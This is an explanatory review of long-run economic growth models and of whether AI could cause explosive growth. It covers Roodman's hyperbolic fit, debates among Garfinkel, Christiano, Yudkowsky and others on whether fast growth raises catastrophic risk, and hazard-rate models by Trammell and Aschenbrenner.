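Fitting the model to output since 10,000 BC, with one observation per decade after 1950, gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05). At that value, each doubling takes about 32% less time than the one before. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69. That probability accounts only for randomness within the model, not for the chance that the model is wrong.

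Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the date. When Roodman raised or lowered the whole series by the margins of error described in the previous section, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. Starting the series a million years ago gave 2060 when he used every year since 1950, and 2041 when he used one year per decade.

Recent growth has a much bigger effect. When he stopped the data in 2000, the median year was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years, when growth was ordinary, made the median sixteen years later. DeLong's series, also stopped in 2000, gave a median of 2022, which has passed without the projected event.

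The date also comes out early because the fitted curve runs well above the actual economy. Without random shocks, reaching infinity in 2047 with B = 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but growth averaged 3.7% over the previous two decades. If growth starts instead at 3.4%, the average since 2000, the same B puts the singularity at around 2080. The 2047 date therefore depends on the old pattern resuming and on growth quickly catching up with the fitted curve.

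Roodman reports problems with his own model. Growth was surprisingly fast relative to the model at the height of the industrial revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind. Truly random shocks shouldn't come in long runs like that. The model does much worse on income per person, where the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC.

He also does not expect infinite output, because real inventions take time to spread, people would change how much they save and invest as growth took off, and the Earth receives a limited flow of useful energy. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots upward and then crashes to zero. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

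Roodman's reasoning is partly theoretical. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Roodman ran two simulations that differed only in the initial amount of everything except people, 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively, while the second dwindled away.

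### Garfinkel's objection and Christiano's reply

Both models rely on the premodern figures to show how growth changed before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concludes that those figures are too weak to show this. He accepts that growth rose greatly over the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he doubts that the rise continued a much older trend, because a single transition would explain the evidence at least as well.

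Garfinkel's most striking example is Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which, as far as he can tell, all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at population estimates based on archaeological remains, which economists had not used for this purpose, and found them weakly in tension with steady acceleration. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures ending in 1700, his range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for constant exponential growth. He puts little weight on even this result because the data are so poor.

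Christiano conceded a good deal about the data in a reply comment. The usual argument for early acceleration is that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the early estimates are off and population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives growth of about 100-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which Christiano finds far more plausible. Roodman's figures, described in the previous section, show output rising about 50-fold between 10,000 BC and year 1. If the estimate for year 1 is too low by a factor of two, there may have been almost no acceleration between the invention of farming and the end of the Middle Ages.

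Christiano has other reasons for still favoring continuous acceleration. The figures after 1500, which are the best available, show growth speeding up over several centuries, and three exponentials fit that pattern badly. A model with three exponentials also has more numbers to adjust, and without trustworthy premodern data, he thinks the simpler model should be the default.

Garfinkel answers that a drawn-out transition would produce much the same growth pattern after 1500. The arrival of potatoes and corn from the Americas also gave population a one-off boost in those centuries. He finds it hard to believe that one equation could describe growth in foraging, farming and industrial societies. Premodern farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscle, most of their people had no schooling, and organized research played almost no part in their growth.

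Christiano objects that a long list of differences points to gradual change, unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel thinks they did shift together, over the same few centuries, partly because one change led to another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, where expanding trade raised wages, high wages made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

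Their conclusions are closer than this suggests. Garfinkel considers the two stories about equally plausible. Christiano says that from history alone he can conclude only "maybe, maybe not" about whether growth will take off soon. Even if past growth sped up in one-off jumps, it could jump again. Davidson points out in his full report for Open Philanthropy that anyone who uses past jumps to argue against future acceleration has to explain why there won't be any more.

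In an earlier blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano was more confident that acceleration would eventually return. He argued that history is best measured in doublings instead of years. Using DeLong's figures without the new-goods adjustment, he listed the doublings since year 1 as taking 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the latest still unfinished after more than 20 years. Measured this way, the recent slowdown is a small part of the record.

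A commenter used the same measure against him, pointing out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen by almost half. The commenter could find no earlier run of three doublings that ended with slower growth. Davidson notes that growth also seems to have slowed in the thousand years after year 1 before picking up again, but that whole period is a single doubling on Christiano's list, so the present slowdown has already lasted longer when measured in doublings. The slowdown doesn't rule out another acceleration, which would need only a new cause.

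### More people, more ideas

Davidson notes that most papers on long-run growth explain past acceleration by a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution. Another prominent explanation, which has more bearing on AI, relies on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, which the economist Paul Romer built into growth theory. Two farmers can use the same plowing method at the same time, but not the same ox. If a society doubles its land, tools and workers, it can run two copies of everything it did before, so output doubles. If the extra people also come up with better methods, every farm can use them, and output more than doubles.

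While most people lived near subsistence, extra output meant that more children survived. This created a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, those ideas increased food production, and the extra food supported more people. Davidson illustrates this with a society that needs 100 new ideas to double its population. At first, the few people alive take 3,000 years to think of them. The larger population needs only 1,000 years for the next 100 ideas, and the one after that only 300.

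Some of Kremer's evidence for the loop doesn't depend on world totals. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since the end of the last ice age. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. There are 120 possible orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But five regions is a very small sample, and regions that could feed more people in 10,000 BC may have had other advantages.

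From about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Poorer countries followed, and average births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. More output now raised incomes instead of population. If the loop had been driving acceleration, growth in the leading economies should have stopped speeding up at about this time, and it did. Income per head in those economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900.

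The timing supports the theory, but the steadiness of growth since then is harder to explain. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at about the same pace. The usual explanation is that the number of researchers kept rising exponentially, which just made up for ideas becoming harder to find. In work published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates about a 75% chance that theories of this kind are right. They suggest that growth will slow, because a slowly growing population can't supply an ever faster-growing number of researchers. Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will take about 50 years to double.

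### How AI could close the loop again

If AI systems could do any job that people do, including research, extra output could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and more output. This would restore the feedback loop, and it could run faster than before because building a computer takes much less time than raising a child.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when such a loop speeds up and when it fizzles out. They write output as

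Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which includes computers running AI. The exponent β shows how strongly output responds to more capital. Research raises A, but each improvement makes the next one harder. Estimates for the US economy imply that a permanent doubling of research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling both capital and research therefore multiplies output by

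2^β × 2^0.32 = 2^(β + 0.32)

If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles. This leaves more to invest relative to the size of the economy, so growth speeds up.

For today's machines, β is around 0.3, because most production also needs workers, and investment can't create more workers. The exponent comes to 0.62, so the feedback loop dies out. With AI that could replace every worker, β could be close to 1, and doubling the inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5. This holds even if ideas get no easier to find, because the 0.32 already reflects how hard they have become to find.

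Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that if AI workers are cheap enough to build, an economy can grow explosively just by building more of them, without any new ideas. In their model this happens when one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that cost, an ordinary savings rate of 20% is enough. However, nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and the estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain's. They add that automating many jobs in a short period could cause at least a temporary surge in output.

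The review then goes through nine objections. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously, but they think it would need lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect. They complain that many of the other objections lack numbers. For example, the fact that land and energy are limited doesn't show that those limits would hold growth below 30%. Their even odds of explosive growth by 2100 reflect these doubts, along with the risk of using economic models so far outside the conditions economists built them for.

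Davidson is more cautious and gives explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%. He multiplies two estimates: a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. The first estimate dates from 2021, and someone who is now much more confident about AI can raise it. But even raising it to 100% would bring the total to only about a third, unless the second estimate also rose.

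Economists have generally expected much less. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert was 90% sure that growth in output per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The experts were shown growth rates for the twentieth century only and weren't asked about advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen if such AI existed.

### Tasks that resist automation

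The most serious objection is that AI might automate much of the work and still leave a few slow tasks that limit the overall pace. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy explains this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something takes a huge number of different tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half take as long as before unless the displaced workers move to them. Moving those workers doubles the number of people on each remaining task, so invention as a whole goes only twice as fast.

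Suppose machines take over 1% of tasks every year, but ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work. The two effects cancel out, and growth continues at 2% forever. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century rather well. Machines replaced dockworkers, welders and the clerks who did calculations by hand, yet growth did not speed up. In this model, explosive growth requires either much faster automation or the automation of everything.

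Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, replies that past inventions each automated a small share of work and often required factories to reorganize around them. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and investors could keep adding computing power. He thinks output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks still needed people, so growth would be explosive for a while if automation took decades rather than a century. Bottlenecks might also make the eventual jump in output bigger, because automating the last slow task would release all the productivity it had been holding back.

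In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu each estimated the chance that economic growth would be ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI automated the vast majority of human tasks. Besiroglu gave 65%, and Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

Economists have since tried to measure how much bottlenecks limit growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the process. A weak link is a task that limits the whole system, as a single rubber seal did when it failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Jones cites computers as evidence, since a desktop has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

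The blog Conversable Economist (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he assumes makes up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by just 19%. Spread over twenty years, that would add a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth and shorten a doubling time of 23 years to about 18.

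The 19% depends heavily on how well plentiful inputs can make up for scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every input is essential. In the standard formula, if half of all inputs become unlimited and the other half stay fixed, output is multiplied by

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ = 0.2 this comes to 1.19, which matches Jones's figure. With σ = 0.5 output doubles, and with σ = 0.8 it grows sixteenfold. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit. Much of the argument therefore depends on σ, which nobody has been able to observe for an economy full of AI workers.

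Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for guidance in the history of US automation. They model production as a set of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1. About half of past growth came from shifting tasks from people to machines, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The economy gains from this shift because machines improve faster than people. In the March draft, machines' productivity rises at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' on the same kinds of task. The draft includes a warning that its numbers may change.

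The paper's forecasts range widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes it as finding that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable some time after 2100. That would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. But in the fastest scenario, where every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). At that rate the economy doubles in under six years. Bayesian Investor still finds this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

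The economists are right that electricity, engines and computers all transformed work without visibly raising the long-run growth rate of the US economy. But each left many tasks to people, so we can't tell from them what would happen if people had almost none left to do. Jones agrees that removing enough weak links would speed up growth. He differs from Besiroglu mainly on how long it will take to remove them.

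AI could be dangerous even while growth is still slow. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers closer. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but someone who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology lab has to damage only one.

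## Why might fast growth be dangerous in itself?

There are two main arguments that fast growth is dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, compares research on safe AI with AI research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the speed of technology with the speed of elections, negotiations and human thought.

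### Yudkowsky's race

Yudkowsky starts by granting that growth is a large part of what makes the twenty-first century better than the Middle Ages. If technology simply kept advancing steadily, he would still count growth as good. His doubts come from a particular picture of the future. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, a vastly capable AI whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. Unfriendly AI is just as capable but has other goals. His argument goes roughly like this:

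1. How the long-run future turns out depends mainly on whether people build friendly AI before someone builds the unfriendly kind.
2. Friendly AI needs deep theory, above all a theory of how an AI can keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. The insights build on one another, so the work is serial. Nobody can start on the fourth step until someone has finished the third.
3. Unfriendly AI needs less theory. Researchers can cobble it together from many separate pieces, so more of them can work in parallel, and raw computing power can make up for what they don't understand.
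4. A richer economy puts more money and people into both.

Extra growth could speed up the arrival of unfriendly AI more than it speeds up safety work. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than one of 2035. He tentatively concluded that a world growing at 1% a year had a better chance of a good outcome than one growing at 4%.

He anticipated replies that growth gives altruists more to donate, might bring forward technology for raising human intelligence, and lets more gifted people become researchers. His answer to each was roughly that AI research in general gets the same boost and can use it better.

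He wanted to know whether a decent person should take up or avoid opportunities to increase economic growth. He had a few ideas of his own for doing so, including a network of driverless electric cars, and felt uneasy about publishing them. He was not proposing that anyone slow the world economy. He expected such attempts to have very little effect and thought many of them would be risky.

### How likely is the whole chain?

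Christiano replied in the comments that the argument depends on too many claims being true at once. He listed five, gave none of them more than even odds, and put the probability that all five are true at under 1%. Yudkowsky replied with his own estimates.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The type of AI matters most for the future | at most 1:1 | 5:1 to 10:1 |
| It will happen soon, and relevant work has begun | at most 1:1 | beside the point |
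| A theory of stable goals decides which type comes first | at most 1:1 | 2:1 to 4:1, together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | at most 1:1 | (see above) |
| A bit more growth noticeably changes how parallel AI work is | at most 1:1 | 10:1 or better |

Yudkowsky didn't multiply his probabilities, but their product is between 50% and 70%. He also complained that any event looks improbable once someone breaks it into enough steps. A critic could have made a moon landing seem impossible by listing enough requirements, some of them unnecessary. He has a point here, because the third and fourth claims overlap a good deal. Christiano replied that the argument does describe one specific path to disaster, while growth could affect the future in many other ways.

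Christiano's estimate of the size of the effect is harder to answer. He guessed that, if the argument is right, a 1% boost to productivity lasting one year would make the future 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that the argument is right, the expected loss is 0.00002%, or one part in five million. He thought the effect of growth on the risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger.

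With Yudkowsky's odds instead of Christiano's, the loss is about 0.001%. That isn't obviously negligible, since a 0.001% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. But a 1% boost to world output also saves lives, and nobody in the discussion calculated how many. Yudkowsky said he was asking only about the direction of the effect. He hadn't yet seen an equally plausible story in which growth helps.

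### Which premise carries the argument?

Wei Dai, another commenter, gave a numerical example of the race. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit on the second. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If economic growth of 5% a year raises both kinds of work at the same rate, Dai estimated that it would arrive after about 35 years.

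The next table extends his example to Yudkowsky's growth rates of 1% and 4%. The last column assumes that friendly AI also needs a serial chain of insights that takes fifty years, no matter how many people work on it.

| Growth | Unfriendly AI arrives after | Units of safety work done by then | Fifty-year chain complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 years | 100 | yes, with 50 years to spare |
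| 1% | 70 years | 100 | yes, with 20 years to spare |
| 4% | 41 years | 100 | no, 9 years short |
| 5% | 37 years | 100 | no, 13 years short |

The third column is the same in every row. If growth speeds up both kinds of work equally, the race ends sooner, but safety work is just as far behind when it does. It is far behind in all four economies. The faster-growing economies do worse only in the last column, where something takes a fixed number of years however fast the economy grows.

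Dai himself wanted more time because he hoped that something would happen to change the balance of effort before it was too late. If the chance of that is 2% a year, it comes to 87% over 100 years but only about 52% over 37. Faster growth would have to raise the yearly chance above 5% to make up the difference. Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to bring about such a change, people trying to do good by careful reasoning, was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb thought this might be the best single argument against growth, but pointed out that the movement might grow faster in a faster-growing economy.

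The argument therefore doesn't really depend on Yudkowsky's particular theory of stable goals. It works for any slow protective process that growth doesn't speed up much. But it also requires that growth can make the danger arrive sooner. If AI research also needed a fifty-year chain of insights, extra growth could not bring unfriendly AI forward to year 41, and the slow economy would have no advantage.

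### Does growth make research more parallel?

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If population barely grows, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared. Driverless cars, for example, free up the hours a researcher spends driving in traffic. Grace thought growth was more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because everyone can fit more into a year.

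In the discussion under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Christiano agreed with her. The same number of people would be working on AI at any moment, and each would do a larger share of the project. That helps a project that suffers when it is split among too many people.

Grace is right about chores and tools, but it's hard to see how those gains could grow as fast as the economy. A researcher who gains an hour on an eight-hour day gets 12.5% more time, and she gets it only once. World output per person has risen by about 72% since 2000, but few people would claim that a mathematician now does 72% more thinking in a year than in 2000. Grace says growth might speed up many activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she doesn't think this is obviously true. If it is true, her objection doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's argument.

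Serial work can also be spread across more people. Owencb gave peer review as an example and noted that mathematicians have explored new areas of their subject quite quickly, so extra people might help safety research almost as much as they help AI research. He also suspected that richer societies spend proportionally more on work that brings no quick profit, which would favor safety research.

#### Serial limits on AI research

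Yudkowsky's third premise also has a problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard growth models let extra researchers speed up progress without limit. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, usually several times over.

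AI research has similar delays. A training run includes computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments side by side without making any one of them shorter. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find some way to combine their results. Trammell treats useful research effort as the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(researchers and equipment, capacity to use them in parallel)

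If the second quantity grows too slowly, automated research still speeds up progress, but an explosion comes later or not at all. In Yudkowsky's race, extra resources might therefore stop bringing unfriendly AI closer at some point.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually been the tighter limit, so Yudkowsky's third premise looks fairly secure at ordinary rates of growth. But ordinary growth hardly matters for the speed of AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so it doubles every five or six months, while the world economy takes two decades to double. Companies achieved this by spending far more on AI and buying better chips, and an extra percentage point of world growth would have added very little.

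Yudkowsky partly conceded this in 2013, when he agreed with a commenter that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence on research could outweigh the effect of growth. He was also much more confident that slower progress in computer chips would be good news than that a recession would be.

The effect could be large at explosive rates of growth, but the second premise is also doubtful at those rates. Extra computing power could let each AI researcher reason for longer, and an AI could spend the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes on a single problem. A chain of insights that would take humans fifty years might take such a system a few months. But people would then have to rely on an AI to develop the theory they need for judging which AIs are trustworthy.

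### What else growth changes

Christiano expected growth to help because it speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, including education, science, philosophy and better government. It doesn't speed up aging or natural disasters, and he expected it to speed up wars and accidents less than it speeds up everything else. A faster-growing world would then fight fewer wars on the way to any given level of technology. People would also get more education in a lifetime, because they would learn faster and age at the same rate.

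Yudkowsky asked how any of this would lead to safe AI. Growth also speeds up computer science, which he considered the problem. When pressed for an example, Christiano described someone deciding whether to run a new AI or wait. He said that someone who is better educated and isn't trying to win a war is more likely to wait. Yudkowsky replied that they would still face the decision at about the same stage of science, only sooner and after less thought.

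He suggested a cleaner way to put the question. If the world had gone from its 1913 level of development to its 2013 level in ninety years instead of a hundred, would people in 2003 have been better or worse prepared for AI? He called the question subtle and admitted that the debate had made him less sure of his original answer.

Other commenters disagreed about how growth affects people's judgment, though neither side offered evidence. Some expected a stagnant society to be more bitter and more willing to gamble on risky technology. Yudkowsky thought one could just as easily argue that a booming society would rush ahead with everything.

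Growth brings forward solutions as well as dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a formal model of this argument in which faster progress across the board can make catastrophe less likely.

### Elections and crises at higher speed

Yudkowsky identifies research as the slow process, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on decision-making, which is slow because people have to think, talk and learn from their mistakes. The paper illustrates this with a scenario in which the last century's technology arrives in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and someone tests an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

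The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, Kennedy's 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours and nothing would change. But people can't think ten times faster, so the paper offers a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It would be surprising if people governed as well under those conditions as they do now.

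Elections make the mismatch easy to calculate. If output doubles every D years, a four-year term multiplies it by 2^(4/D). At a doubling time of 23 years,

2^(4/23) = 1.13

so output grows by 13% between elections. The last column of the table shows how short a term would have to be for output to grow by only 13%.

| Doubling time | Output after a four-year term | Term with 13% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
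| 23 years | 1.13 times as large | 4 years |
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 21 months |
| 2.6 years | 2.9 times | 5 months |
| 1 year | 16 times | 9 weeks |
| 3 months | 65,536 times | 16 days |

If the economy doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold over a four-year term, and voters would have only one chance to choose a government in that time. An economy growing 3% a year grows by about 12.5% over the same term. To keep growth between elections that low, a country whose economy doubled yearly would have to vote about every nine weeks, and nobody could run a serious national election that often.

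Economic output is only a rough guide to how many hard decisions a government faces. A sixteenfold increase in solar panels may require few new laws, while a single new weapon may require a treaty. The paper is about technological progress, which it predicts will speed up before industrial output does. Some fields would also advance much faster than others. Mathematics and software could move quickly, but drug trials would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

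Some institutions can act faster than others. An election date is often set by law, but a parliament can replace a prime minister within days, as Britain's did in May 1940. People can speed up treaties and court cases if they want to. AI advisers could help, though a person still has to understand the advice before acting on it. Trial and error seems hardest to speed up. A society can't learn which laws work by living under them for a generation if the economy doubles twenty times in that generation.

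The paper claims that such speed would create distinctive challenges worth preparing for, but explicitly does not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress. The same acceleration could bring cures and better tools for cooperation. So the argument gives a reason to expect more mistakes per decision, but doesn't establish whether the total harm would be greater.

### Japan, China and the postwar boom

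If rapid growth were very dangerous in itself, the fastest-growing countries should have been in visible trouble. Maddison's figures include two large economies that doubled in under a decade and kept up that pace for more than twenty years.

| Economy | Annual growth | Doubling time | Income per head as a share of the US level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 7.8 years | from 20% to 69% |
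| China, 1978–2003 | 7.9% | 9.2 years | from 5% to 17% |
| World, 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14.5 years | from 22% to 25% |
| United States, 1950–1973 | 3.9% | 18 years | |

China's official statistics show even faster growth, of more than 9% a year. Neither China nor Japan collapsed, and both became much richer. Japan held regular elections throughout, while its economy typically grew by more than 40% in four years. So democratic institutions can keep working when an economy grows three times as fast as the world economy does now.

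Governments don't always respond quickly to the harms that come with growth. In 1956, doctors in the Japanese city of Minamata reported a mysterious disease of the nervous system. It came from mercury that a chemical factory was releasing into the bay, but the government didn't officially name the cause until 1968. By then, Japan's economy had roughly tripled. Delays like this are one reason people worry about fast growth. But the Japanese parliament then passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session in 1970. Britain grew far more slowly and still took longer to act. John Evelyn published a pamphlet against London's coal smoke in 1661, and Parliament didn't pass the Clean Air Act until 1956.

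These cases are much weaker evidence about growth at the frontier, where nobody has used the technology before and so there is nobody to copy. Japan and China grew largely by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had. They could see what cars, steelworks and power stations did elsewhere, and copy safety rules as well as designs. Mercury poisoning was already known in 1956, although its route through fish to people was a new discovery.

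Much of the world's fastest growth, between 1950 and 1973, came from Japan and Western Europe catching up with the United States, where income per head grew by only about 2.4% a year. The most dangerous technology of the period spread much faster than the American economy grew. The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 31,000 in 1967, doubling its stockpile about every two and a half years, while its economy took about 18 years to double. Slower growth would have left the country somewhat poorer, but it probably wouldn't have made the Cuban missile crisis much safer.

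Our survival through these decades is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to study a boom that had ended in human extinction. Historians would have noticed, though, if fast growth regularly caused smaller catastrophes that killed, say, a tenth of a country's people. But even Japan grew slowly compared with the forecasts, because output that doubles every year grows more in four years than Japan's did in twenty-three.

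The American war economy is probably the closest example of very fast growth at the frontier, but it is weak evidence about what such growth would do in peacetime. On Maddison's figures, US output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, and the country built the first atomic bombs in 1945. This fits the fear fairly well, since a fast-growing economy produced a weapon that could destroy cities before anyone had agreed on how to control it. But the war caused both the growth and the bomb. Much of the growth came from putting idle workers and factories back to use after the Depression, and the government built the bomb because it was at war.

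## What do economic models say about growth and the risk of catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and his critics argued mainly about whether growth makes catastrophe more or less likely. Economists have also tried to derive the size of the effect from models with a few stated assumptions. The most important assumption is about where the danger comes from. Some technologies are dangerous for as long as they exist, while others are dangerous mainly when someone first tries them.

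### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the world has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the hazard rate changes over time, the chance of survival is

S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

Economists call the integral of the hazard rate, or the area under its graph over time, the cumulative risk. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 46 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.046, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.046), or 4.5%.

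Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the area under the hazard curve grows without limit. Humanity can last indefinitely only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total area is 0.144, which gives an 87% chance that the catastrophe never happens. If it falls only in proportion to 1/t, the area is still infinite and catastrophe is still certain.

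Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the present risk from human activity at 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. It is a convention rather than a measurement. They also cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in 870,000 a year. If both numbers are right, the risk from human activity is now hundreds of times the risk from natural disasters.

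### When existing technology is the danger

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year that nuclear arsenals exist, whether or not anyone invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The world passes through the same levels of technology however fast it grows, so faster growth means it spends less time at each level.

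Suppose a dangerous stage lasts for two doublings of the economy, with a hazard of 0.1% a year. At a 23-year doubling time, the stage takes 46 years and the chance of catastrophe is 4.5%. At a five-year doubling time it takes ten years and the chance is 1%. The general formula adds up risk over levels of technology instead of years:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so more speed means less risk.

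This remains true if technology becomes more dangerous for a while. Faster growth then makes the hazard rate rise sooner, and people living at the time would see the danger increasing. Without the acceleration, however, humanity would still pass through the same dangerous levels, only later and more slowly. In this model, a lasting acceleration never lowers the chance of long-run survival. At worst it makes no difference, if the hazard rate never falls far enough and catastrophe is certain with or without it.

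Stopping growth would eventually be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might drop at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe. A temporary boom can also be harmful, because if output jumps ahead and later falls back to its old path, the world may have spent extra time at a more dangerous level without getting through any dangerous period sooner.

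This holds only if growth speeds up everything that affects the risk, including protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve only with the passage of time, so faster technological progress doesn't speed them up. In that case, accelerating technology can turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. Yudkowsky feared something similar.

In the table, the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles whenever the economy doubles, until people finish building protection that ends the danger.

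| Economy's doubling time | Risk if protection takes two doublings | Risk if protection takes 46 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 2.1% | 99% |

With a five-year doubling time, the economy doubles about nine times in 46 years, and by the end the hazard rate is 59% a year. So the case for faster growth depends heavily on whether protective work keeps pace with the economy.

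### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The first model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model does, because it treats safety as a luxury. Someone who can barely feed her family needs her money for food more than for pandemic monitoring. When people are rich, an extra dollar of consumption adds little to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so they will give up more consumption to stay alive.

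In the model, A is the most that a society could consume and x is the fraction that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the society keeps consuming the same fraction, the hazard rate doubles. But if the society keeps its consumption at the old level, x halves, and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Growth therefore lets people become safer without becoming poorer, but only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, the hazard rate can't fall unless consumption does, and in the long run people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing.

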